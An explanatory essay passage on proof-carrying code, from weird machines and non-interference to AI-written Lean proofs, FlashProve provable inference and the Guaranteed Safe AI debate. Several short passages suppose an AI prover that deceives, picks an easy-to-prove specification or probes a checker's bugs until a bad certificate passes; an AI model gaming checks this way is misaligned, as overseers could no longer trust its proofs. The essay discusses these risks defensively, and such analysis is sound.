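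Even detailed models have gaps. *The Weird Machines in Proof-Carrying Code* (Vanegue, 2014) examines the memory model of the verified compiler CompCert. The model doesn't let a program change a pointer one byte at a time, which blocks attacks that overwrite part of a pointer. But it doesn't support bit fields of arbitrary length, so it can't describe a program that converts between 31-bit and 32-bit integers.

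### Weird machines

Security researchers use the term *weird machine* for unintended computation that an attacker can cause in someone else's system. The reading list *What are Weird Machines?* includes an attack that combined Rowhammer with a Windows feature that stores identical memory pages only once.

Vanegue argues that proof-carrying code is vulnerable to weird machines because a certificate doesn't show that a program performs only the computation its author intended. He represents a program as a graph of blocks, each a list of instructions that normally run in order. He then adds "weird" blocks, which omit some of the instructions but keep the rest in order. Instructions can be skipped if an exception interrupts a block, if execution starts in the middle of one, or if the processor skips an instruction because of its internal state. The attacker looks for a sequence of weird states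 that leads to a goal, such as reading a password or getting the program to accept a false login.

If the processor skips line 5 of the program that adds 1 to a data word, it never tests the tag, and the program writes to the data word even when the tag is 0. The remaining six instructions are the same program that could not get a certificate. The proof doesn't cover this run because the abstract machine never skips an instruction.

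Vanegue also describes a problem he calls *proof aliasing*, in which the same proof fits two different programs. For example, the program that adds 100 to the data word can use the proof of the program that adds 1. In an ideal system, he suggests, each proof would fit only one program, or programs that differ only in their register names. But a producer would then need a new proof after every small optimization, even one that doesn't affect the program's results.

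Any program that fits the proof still obeys the policy, so aliasing doesn't weaken the safety guarantee. It is a problem only for people who treat a valid certificate as evidence that nobody has altered the program, which Vanegue calls a "widespread misconception". He recommends combining proof-carrying code with digital signatures.

Vanegue's other suggestion is to use *linear logic*, in which a proof must use each assumption exactly once. Ordinary logic lets us prove F ⇒ (F ∧ F) by using F twice, but in linear logic we would have to start with two copies of F. A linear proof could track resources such as registers and memory cells, leaving an attacker less room for extra computation. But legitimate programs often store a result and use it several times, and Vanegue knew of no complete theory or implementation of linear proof-carrying code.

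Vanegue doesn't demonstrate an attack on a working system, and he leaves a full definition of weird machines and an illustrative example to future work. Using an assumption twice in a proof doesn't make a program execute anything twice, so it is unclear how much linear logic would help. His case about abstraction is stronger, because an attacker who can choose the program can look for the machine details that the model omits.

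### Secrets and other properties of several runs

A host may want to make sure that a program doesn't reveal a secret. Consider three programs that read a secret bit and return a public one:

| Program | Result if the secret is 0 | Result if the secret is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A: always return 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: always return 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C: return the secret | 0 | 1 |

A and B reveal nothing about the secret, so a policy that judges each run separately has to accept all their runs. Every run of C is the same as a run of A if the secret is 0, or a run of B if it is 1. The policy therefore has to accept C too, although C reveals the secret every time.

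Necula and Lee's verification condition covers every starting state, but it considers each run on its own, and we have to compare two runs to see that C leaks. In *Hyperproperties* (2009), Clarkson and Schneider define a *hyperproperty* as a property of a program's whole set of runs. They note that a program can lose secrecy when its behavior becomes more restricted. For example, a system that randomly outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit can produce the same outputs whatever the secret is. If a programmer changes it to always output the secret bit, every remaining run was already possible, but the system now leaks.

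The usual formal definition of secrecy is *non-interference*. For a program without random choices, *Hyper Hoare Logic* (2023) defines it as the requirement that any two runs with the same public inputs have the same public outputs, even if their secret inputs differ.

Barthe, D'Argenio and Rezk (2011), in *Secure information flow by self-composition*, turn this into an ordinary safety property. They take a program P, make a copy P′ with every variable renamed, and run P followed by P′. If L is the public input and O the public output, the condition to prove is:

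if L = L′ before P; P′ runs, then O = O′ afterwards

One run of the combined program contains two runs of the original, so the standard methods for verification conditions apply. Program A's condition requires 0 = 0, which is true. Program C's condition requires the two secrets to be equal, which is false if one is 0 and the other is 1. A host could use its existing generator and checker, but it would have to make the copy itself, because a producer could supply a copy of some other program.

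Strict non-interference rules out some useful programs. *Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015) applies self-composition to a password check that returns "true" if the guess L equals the secret H. If two runs use the same guess but only one has a matching secret, their results differ, so the check fails the condition. Every password check has to reveal whether the guess was right. Barthe and colleagues also cover policies that permit a controlled release of information. Such a policy could compare only pairs of runs where the guess is right in both or wrong in both. The password check would then pass, but a version that also revealed the password's first letter would not.

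The main alternative is an *information-flow type system*, which labels each variable as secret or public. It forbids a program to copy a secret value into a public variable, or to change a public variable in a branch that depends on a secret. A host can usually check such types automatically, and can check each part of a program separately. However, the rules reject some harmless programs. Reid (2019), in *Secure information flow by self composition*, gives this example:

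```
output := secret
output := 0
```

Self-composition accepts the program because the final output is always 0, but a typical type system rejects the first line. Self-composition is more precise, but there may be no automatic way to find the proof. Type systems also need a new proof of soundness for each new language or policy. *Abstract Certification of Global Non-Interference in Rewriting Logic* (2010) points out that several verification methods for information flow don't produce a certificate, so a host that didn't trust the producer would have to repeat the analysis.

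Self-composition in this form compares only runs that finish. A program that returns 0 if the secret is 1 and loops forever if it is 0 therefore satisfies the condition, even though anyone who waits long enough can guess the secret. The condition also ignores running time and the cache, so it wouldn't detect a Spectre attack unless the model included them as public outputs.

Some properties require more than two copies. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that splits a secret into k shares and must never output all k of them, even over many runs. Checking this requires comparing k runs. For a limit on the average response time over all runs, no fixed number of copies is enough, because any group of slow runs is acceptable if the system has enough fast ones. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) surveys the languages developed for such properties over the past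 decade.

A host can sometimes use a stricter rule about single runs instead. In an example Necula takes from Fred Schneider, a program may read local files and send data over the network, but it may not send anything after it has read a file. Necula gives the generator's model a register that records each read and each send. For each send, the producer has to prove that the register contains no earlier read. This keeps file contents off the network, but it also prevents a program from sending even the word "done" after it has read a file.

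### After the check

The host checks a program once and may run it for months, so the program and its environment have to stay as the proof assumes. If the producer can still write to the memory that holds the program, they can replace an instruction after the check. To prevent this, the host can copy the program into private memory, check the copy, and make it read-only.

The 1996 abstract machine keeps instructions separate from memory, so no store can change them. Real processors usually keep instructions and data in the same memory, so the host has to enforce the separation. In Appel's model, instructions are numbers in memory, so a proof has to account for any store that might overwrite one. Vanegue advises against policies that let programs modify their own code or execute data, because an attacker could use this to generate new code after the check.

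Other threads can also break the proof's assumptions. The program that updates a data word reads the tag at line 3 and writes the data at line 6. Suppose the kernel, running on another processor, sets the tag to 0 between these two lines. The program then writes to the word after the kernel has withdrawn permission. The proof doesn't cover this case, because in the abstract machine only the program changes memory.

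The precondition can state that the kernel will not change the entry while the program runs. Alternatively, the designer can use a model in which other threads may change shared memory between any two instructions. In that model, the value read at line 3 no longer justifies the write at line 6, so the program needs a lock to get a certificate. The same applies to interrupts that change the entry.

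The host may also change its policy. Suppose a kernel has always given its filters packets of at least 64 bytes, and then starts to give them packets of 40 bytes. A filter that reads the word at offset 48 has a valid certificate under the old policy but is unsafe under the new one. The kernel has to check its installed filters again before the change takes effect. In the Java system that Colby and colleagues describe, the host discards the proof after installation, so it would need a new one from the producer.

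Existing proofs still apply after a policy change if the new precondition implies the old one and the rest of the policy stays the same. For example, a kernel can raise the minimum packet length from 64 to 128 bytes without rechecking any filters.

Necula and Lee suggest that a producer could even propose a new policy, including its proof rules, to the host. The host would accept the policy if it could show that the policy implies some basic notion of safety. This would help producers who use new languages, but the host would need a trustworthy way to compare policies.

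### Safe programs that the host refuses

Even with a perfect policy and model, some safe programs will not get a certificate. Henry Rice proved in 1953 that if some computable functions have a property and others don't, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the function it computes has that property. A similar argument applies to safety.

Take any program Q that needs no input and makes no forbidden access. Add an instruction at the end that writes to address 0, which the policy protects. The longer program is unsafe if Q finishes, and safe if Q runs forever.

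Suppose an automatic producer could eventually find a certificate for every safe program. We could run Q and the producer at the same time. If Q finishes, we will see it finish. If Q runs forever, the longer program is safe, so the producer will eventually find its certificate. Either way, we would learn whether Q finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this for every program, so no such producer exists.

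People can't avoid this limit by writing the proofs themselves. A computer could search through all possible certificates in order of length and would eventually find any that a person could write. So for any sound set of rules, some safe programs have no certificate. The argument applies to computers with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, but even one kilobyte of memory has 2^8,192 possible states, too many to examine.

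The producer can avoid the problem with a run-time check, as with any address that is hard to prove safe. In the example, the program can test the address before the last write and stop if it is 0, so nobody has to find out whether Q finishes. The test never fails if the original program was safe; otherwise, the new program stops before it does any harm.

Necula concludes that proof-carrying code can in principle enforce any safety policy that an interpreter could enforce with run-time checks. The producer can put the interpreter's checks into the program and prove that they are sufficient. A counter can also force a loop to stop. Run-time checks are less useful for secrecy. They can enforce a cautious rule, such as not sending anything after reading a file, but they can't compare the current run with one that had a different secret.

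Refusing a safe program makes the system less useful, whereas a faulty policy or model can make it unsafe. After a refusal, the host is unchanged and the producer knows that something is wrong. If the policy permits too much or the processor differs from its model, the host runs the program without warning. Designers therefore have good reason to accept some unnecessary refusals. Refusals can still weaken security indirectly, for example if a refused program was meant to detect attacks, or if frequent refusals frustrate operators into turning off the check.

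## AI systems as authors and subjects of certificates

AI systems now write certificates for ordinary programs, and some of these run to millions of lines. Researchers also attach certificates to individual actions by an AI system, such as requesting a refund or answering a question. A certificate that an AI system is itself safe would be far more ambitious and remains mostly a proposal.

### Proofs from an unreliable author

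Language models make mistakes when they write proofs, and someone could train one to deceive. A host can use their proofs anyway, because a sound checker accepts only valid certificates, whoever wrote them.

A reviewer who reads the code, whether a person or another AI system, gives weaker protection than a sound proof checker. If the reviewer approves one bad program in 100, a producer who submits 1,000 bad programs will get about ten approved. A sound checker approves none, however many the producer submits. The host can therefore use a model that gets 999 of 1,000 proofs wrong, discarding those and keeping the one that passes.

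Repeated attempts are more dangerous if the checker has a bug. A model that tries thousands of odd certificates and keeps whatever passes could find a gap like the unchecked steps in the eBPF Certificate Framework, even if nobody intended it to.

Some of these proofs are too long for anyone to read. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced in November 2026 that he had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, open since 1859, with help from the company's model Claude. He published about 17 million lines of Lean instead of a readable argument. The organisation that develops Lean ran its checker on them and declared "full confidence" in the result. Programmers have written Lean's kernel, the small part that checks proofs, in several languages, so people can also compare results from independent versions.

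People still have to read the statement that the proof establishes. Stating the Riemann Hypothesis takes only a few lines of Lean once a library has defined the zeta function, but a statement about a real program can take thousands of lines. An error in that statement does as much harm as an error in a safety policy.

Suppose a model has to prove that two people can agree on a secret key over a public network. In Diffie–Hellman key exchange, the classic method, each person sends the other a number, and an eavesdropper can't feasibly compute the key from the two numbers. But an attacker who can replace the numbers can agree on one key with each person and read everything they send. If the specification describes an attacker who only listens, a valid proof doesn't rule out this attack. The model's motives then matter again, because a model that writes both the statement and the proof can choose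 a statement that is easy to prove.

CE Labs, which publishes the cryptographic library libcrux, wrote in February 2026 that nobody had found bugs in its verified code. Symbolic Software (2026) replied that it had found three bugs, two of them in the mathematical specification of ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on keys. If that is right, a proof that the code matches the specification could not have caught those two.

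AI help has made proofs faster to write. Lean FRO (2026) describes how Ilya Sergey verified the borrow checker of Move, a language for financial contracts, in 27 working days and 39,000 lines. The estimate without AI was five to six months. Claude repaired proofs and handled routine cases, but Sergey had to find the new proof strategies. Cai and colleagues used AI tools in a similar way to build Keel.

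### Signal's library, down to the machine code

In November 2026, Google DeepMind applied this division of labour to a much larger program, libsignal, the library that the messaging app Signal uses to encrypt messages. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents proved security properties of the library's compiled code for the 64-bit Arm processors (AArch64) found in most phones.

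People and AI agents wrote the specifications together, and human experts reviewed every one. In Lean, the agents also defined the AArch64 instructions and described memory, system calls and Linux processes. Other agents then searched for proofs without human guidance. The system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel checked it against the approved specification, so an agent could not make its task easier by changing the statement. Necula and Lee's host computes the verification condition itself for the same reason.

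The proofs cover two parts of the Signal protocol. PQXDH is the handshake in which two people establish a shared secret, even if one of them is offline. The Triple Ratchet then keeps changing the keys during the conversation. Among the properties proved are:

- *forward secrecy*: someone who steals the current keys can't read earlier messages;
- *post-compromise security*: the conversation becomes secret again after a temporary theft of keys;
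- *authentication*: each person is talking to the person they think they are.

The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean in total. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* divides them into about 1.2 million lines on the protocol's mathematics and 5.3 million that connect the mathematics to the machine instructions. The summary of the company's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives a lower figure of "over three million".

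All of this depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor definitions, or some 500 printed pages, that people have to trust. That is only one line for every 250 lines of proof, but about ten times the trusted base of Appel's checker. People also have to trust Lean's kernel, but not the compiler, because the proofs are about the compiled code.

The researchers' account supports the view that the statement being proved is now the weak point. They write that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove", and that most of their effort went into specifications. The agents also audited the result and marked about 1% of the code base for people to recheck.

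To test whether their specifications could distinguish good code from bad, the researchers put two previously fixed bugs back into a separate copy of the library. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that in both cases the system produced a machine-checked proof that the altered version was insecure. This is stronger evidence of a flaw than a failed search for a proof that the code is secure, which could just mean that the agents weren't good enough to find one. The results also show that the specifications are strong enough to exclude these two bugs, but not that they would exclude others.

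Google DeepMind's formal verification of part of the Signal protocol took four weeks. A year earlier, Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* had described proofs for only the core of Signal's new ratchet code and called verification of the full code base "still some distance away". DeepMind built on such earlier work and, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, did not disclose what the project cost. Without that figure, it is hard to know how many other software projects could afford the same kind of verification.

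The proofs cover the library, not the whole Signal app. Libnanews' *Signal* points out that they apply to one Linux build and assume, rather than prove, how the low-level cryptographic components behave. The theorems would still hold if an app used the verified library but copied each message to a stranger before encrypting it.

### Programs for graphics processors

A GPU kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics processor and is unrelated to an operating system kernel. AI systems spend most of their computing time running GPU kernels, and language models now write many of them. These kernels are hard to test because thousands of threads run at once.

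In *LARK*, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026) use AI agents to prove that a GPU kernel computes the same result as a short reference program in PyTorch, a standard library for machine learning. People first define the GPU and its operations in Lean, once for each programming language. A translator then derives the meaning of each new kernel from these definitions. Agents divide the kernel into segments, then prove that the division is correct and that each segment matches its part of the reference program.

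One example program multiplies two matrices. A group of 32 threads copies a strip of each matrix into shared memory, multiplies the strips, and then copies in the next ones. Between these steps the program needs a *barrier*, an instruction that makes each thread wait until all the others have finished reading. If a programmer leaves it out, a fast thread can overwrite data that a slow thread still needs. The program may still pass every test, because on a particular GPU the threads may happen to finish reading in time. LARK requires a proof that no two threads conflict in this way. Without the barrier that proof fails, and Lean identifies two threads that conflict over the same memory cell.

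| Programs tested | Verified |
|---|---|
| KernelCraft benchmark, Level 1, with the model GLM 5.3 | 10 of 12 |
| KernelCraft benchmark, Level 2, with the model Opus 5.5 | 5 of 5 |
| Kernels from widely used software for running language models | 9 of 10 |

The tenth production kernel had a real conflict between threads that nobody had reported. LARK also rejected every kernel that the researchers had altered to compute something else.

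Each LARK certificate lists its assumptions: that the Lean model matches the GPU, that the Lean version of the reference program is correct, and that the host will start the kernel as agreed. These assumptions may not include any property of the kernel itself. The certificate must also include a proof that the starting conditions are possible for every input, because a contradictory precondition would make the theorem vacuously true.

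The theorem has two large gaps, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. One is that it treats numbers as exact, but GPUs round them. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format can't store 100,000,001 exactly. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives the right answer, 1. LARK counts the two calculations as equivalent, so people still have to test for rounding errors.

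The model also gives the GPU unlimited memory. A kernel can therefore write outside the area the host has set aside for it and still get a certificate, as long as the result is correct. Necula and Lee designed their first policy to prevent this kind of write. A host that receives GPU kernels from strangers would also need a proof that each kernel stays within its assigned memory.

### Certificates for an agent's actions

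An AI agent can also take actions, such as booking a flight or approving an invoice, without producing a program for the host to check. In *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, Gabbay (2026) proposes that the agent attach a certificate to the action, and that the recipient refuse any action whose certificate fails verification. He calls this a cryptographic analogue of proof-carrying code.

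The rules for the action start as a logical formula, which Gabbay translates into arithmetic. In his system 0 means "true" and any positive number means "false":

| Logic | Arithmetic |
|---|---|
| a = b | (a − b)² |
| P and Q | P + Q |
| P or Q | P × Q |
| a is within some range | 0 if it is, 1 if it isn't |
| P holds for every entry in a table | the sum of P over all the entries |

A sum of numbers that are never negative is 0 only if they are all 0, which matches "and", and a product is 0 only if at least one of them is 0, which matches "or". We can test this on the refund example in *PCM* (2026), a protocol for messages between agents. Alice lets an agent request a refund that satisfies the formula "the order is 81 and the amount is at most 200". A request for $120 on order 81 gives 0 + 0 = 0, so it is valid. The same request on order 83 gives 2² + 0 = 4, and a request for $250 on order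 81 gives 0 + 1 = 1, so both are invalid.

Longer calculations need a table in which each column points to the column it depends on. In Gabbay's example, a table of powers that shows 2² = 4 must also contain 2¹ = 2 and 2⁰ = 1, with pointers from each step to the one before. A table with only the column for 2² = 4 fails the check because the evidence for the equation is missing, even though the equation is true. The pointers work like references to earlier lines in an ordinary proof.

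A cryptographic proof system then replaces the table with a short certificate. Roughly speaking, the prover commits to polynomials that encode the table, and the checker tests an equation between them at random points. Two different polynomials of degree one million can agree at no more than a million points, so if the checker picks a point at random from 2^128 possibilities, a false equation passes with probability below 2^−108. The checker doesn't have to repeat the calculation, and the certificate can be made to reveal nothing about the private data in the table.

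This guarantee differs from that of a logical proof, because a false formula has no proof if the rules are sound. Short cryptographic certificates for false claims usually do exist, but nobody should be able to find one with a realistic amount of computing power. The host therefore has to trust some cryptographic assumptions as well as its own software.

Gabbay warns that a certificate doesn't show that the specification was the right one. The facts that go into the formula can also be wrong. If a dishonest agent supplies the order number and amount, the certificate proves only that those numbers satisfy the rule, so the host must separately check that order 81 exists and that the customer returned the goods.

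*PCM* deals with part of this problem. Its messages carry Alice's signed permission and evidence that a log contains the relevant records. An agent can narrow the permission when passing it on, but can't widen it. These proofs show who approved what, so they are more like digital signatures than like Necula and Lee's proofs. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) is closer to the original idea. Agents state their commitments in Lean and supply proofs when they prepare calls to other systems, using an AI prover for the difficult proofs.

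Certificates of this kind apply to a model of the agent's software, which may differ from the software itself. *PerMIT* (2026) presents Lean proofs that an attacker can't use an agent's stored memory to change its actions in certain ways. It lists ten differences between the Lean model and the full design and states that the proofs do not establish that a deployed system matches the model.

### Proving which model replied

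Someone who sends a question to an AI company can't see which model answers. The company, or a service in between, could use a cheaper model, and an intruder could alter the reply. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype that attaches a cryptographic proof to each reply. The company first publishes a commitment, which acts as a fingerprint of the model's *weights* (the numbers that determine its behaviour). The proof then shows that the model with this fingerprint produced the reply. The user can check the proof without having or learning the weights.

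The proof doesn't show that the reply is true or safe. If the committed model gives dangerous advice, the advice still comes with a valid proof. FlashProve would be more useful to an outside evaluator who has tested a model and wants to know that the company is serving the same one, though the evidence of safety would still come from the tests.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* gives the costs for Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion weights that uses about 17 billion of them for each *token*, or piece of a word:

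| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | about 39 minutes, once for about 16 million requests |
| Proving | about 110 tokens per second on one H100 GPU |
| Size of the proof for 1,024 tokens | 18.78 MB |
| Checking that proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 seconds on one |
| Overhead compared with running the model normally | about 72 times per GPU, and 94 times at the heaviest load |

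At 110 tokens per second, the prover needs about nine seconds for 1,024 tokens, which is less time than the check takes. In Necula and Lee's experiments, by contrast, checking was thousands of times faster than finding a proof. FlashProve's check is still worthwhile because the user has no other way to verify the calculation. Repeating it would require the secret weights and expensive hardware.

A factor of 72 is too much for most replies. A company could instead prove only a random sample of replies, which the customer chooses afterwards. If the company had secretly used another model for one reply in ten, the chance that 100 random checks would all miss the substitution is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000.

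FlashProve has two checkers, a fast one in C++ and a slow one in Lean. The researchers proved that the Lean checker accepts only what the theorem about the protocol allows. The two checkers agreed on every test proof, but unlike in Keel, no proof connects them. Anthropic doesn't promise that its paper, its Lean protocol and its running code all describe the same system. Nobody has verified the prover, so a bug there could leak information about the weights.

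Clubic's *Anthropic développe un système pour prouver l’identité des modèles d’IA* reports that FlashProve works only with some types of model. Neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory currently plans to use it, according to UA.News's *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*.

### Certifying the AI system itself

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue that the only way to control AI systems more capable than people is to build them so that they provably meet human requirements. However clever an AI system is, they argue, it can't do what is mathematically impossible. They explicitly call for proof-carrying code. In their plan, software carries a proof that it will meet its specification on a given kind of hardware, and the hardware checks the proof before acting. Drones, robots and the chips that run AI systems would reject instructions that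 lack a valid proof.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, turns this idea into a general framework. Tegmark and Omohundro are among its authors. It has three components, which correspond closely to parts of Necula and Lee's system:

| Component | What it provides | Counterpart in proof-carrying code |
|---|---|---|
| World model | a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings | the abstract machine |
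| Safety specification | a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable | the safety policy |
| Verifier | a certificate that the AI system meets the specification in the world model | the theorem prover and the proof checker |

A certificate can prove an upper limit on the probability of harm rather than absolute safety. An AI system that had to certify its own successors would run into the Löbian obstacle.

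Andrew Dickson (2024) argues against these plans in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He objects that the dangers people worry about most lie in the physical world, where a proof can only be about an approximation, though he doesn't dispute that people can prove things about software. Critics argue in particular that nobody can state formally what counts as harm, that nobody has an adequate model of the physical world, and that proofs about large neural networks are out of reach.

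### Stating what counts as harm

The safety policy for a machine that makes DNA to order should forbid sequences that could be used to make a dangerous virus. A list of known viruses is easy to write, but it doesn't cover new ones. A general rule would need a formula that relates a DNA sequence to its effects in the human body and to how an infection would spread between people, and no biologist can write that formula. For harms such as manipulation, it isn't even clear which quantities a formula should include.

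Proponents reply that a specification can be stricter than necessary. For example, it could restrict the DNA machine to making sequences from an approved list. Tegmark and Omohundro also suggest starting with problems that can be stated precisely, such as computer security, and leaving requirements like "don't drive humanity extinct" until later.

The work on Signal shows that this can succeed for secrecy, which sounds almost as vague as harm. But cryptographers had spent decades finding good definitions, and the specifications still took most of the effort. An approved list also excludes new medicines along with new viruses, so such a policy gives up much of what people want from a capable AI system. The reply seems convincing for narrow machines, but it doesn't answer the objection for a general assistant.

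### Modelling the physical world

Dickson argues that the models would be too crude and the measurements too imprecise. In many physical systems, small errors grow quickly. If an error doubles every second, it grows by a factor of 2^60, or about 10^18, in a minute. To predict a position to the nearest millimetre one minute ahead, we would have to measure the starting position to within a millionth of the width of a proton.

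He adds that a proof about a physical device can't travel with the device the way a certificate travels with a program. The host has an exact copy of the program and can compute the formula from it. To find out whether a particular robot matches its description, someone has to inspect the robot, and keep inspecting it as it wears out or people modify it.

Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the framework, answered several critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She explains that the guarantee was always meant to be relative to a world model. The model can allow a range of outcomes rather than predict exactly what will happen, but the proof then has to cover all of them. A device can also keep measuring and correcting its course, so errors don't build up for a full minute.

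Engineers have done this for some machines. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) proved conditions under which advice to climb or descend will keep two aircraft apart, given certain assumptions about how they move. They checked the advice of a system then under development against those conditions and found cases where it did not meet them.

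A model of two aircraft needs only a few numbers, such as their heights and speeds, but a world model for an assistant that talks to millions of people would have to include how those people react. Even models of processors, which engineers design to be predictable, left out effects that Spectre and Rowhammer exposed. Ammann's reply shows that a guarantee doesn't need a perfect model and can instead cover a range of possible behavior. But a range wide enough to include everything people might do would probably include some harm as well, and then no proof would exist.

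### Proving something about a large network

A neural network is a long list of additions, multiplications and simple choices. A common choice, called a ReLU, replaces a negative number by 0 and leaves any other number alone. Take a network that computes

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(1 − x)

If x is between 0 and 1, y = x + (1 − x) = 1. An analysis that keeps a separate interval for each part finds only that each is between 0 and 1, and so that y is between 0 and 2. The eBPF verifier lost the same kind of fact about the two stack traces. An exact analysis can split each ReLU into two cases, but a network with 300 ReLUs can have up to 2^300 combinations, or about 10^90.

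*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented a way to avoid most of these cases and used it to prove properties of drone collision-warning networks of this size. It also showed that the general problem is NP-complete, as is the clerk's search for invoices that add up to a payment. Large language models have billions of weights, and for a model with 200,000 possible tokens, "safe for every prompt" covers more than 10^5,300 prompts of 1,000 tokens alone.

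Tegmark and Omohundro propose to extract what such a network has learned, rewrite it as ordinary code and prove the code safe, rather than verify the network directly. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) made a start in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* by proving minimum accuracies for tiny networks, similar to language models, that pick the largest of a few numbers. A better understanding of the network led to shorter proofs, but small errors that they couldn't explain added up and weakened the results. This work is still very far from extracting the knowledge of a network like Llama 4 Maverick.

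FlashProve proves only that the network produced one particular reply to one particular prompt. Its certificate covers that calculation from beginning to end, but a safety certificate would have to cover all the calculations that nobody has run yet.

The proponents' other answer is to leave the network unverified and check what it produces. AlphaProof Code and LARK do this successfully, even though nobody has proved anything about the networks that wrote the proofs. Tegmark and Omohundro predicted in 2023 that AI systems would soon make formal verification much cheaper, and for software they were right. Dickson doubted that AI would remove the main obstacles in time, because he thought they lay in the models and measurements rather than in the search for proofs. The results of 2026 don't contradict him, since they concern code, processors and mathematics, where people can state exactly what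 is to be proved. When an AI system advises a patient or negotiates a contract, the host can check its output only against the rules someone has managed to write down.
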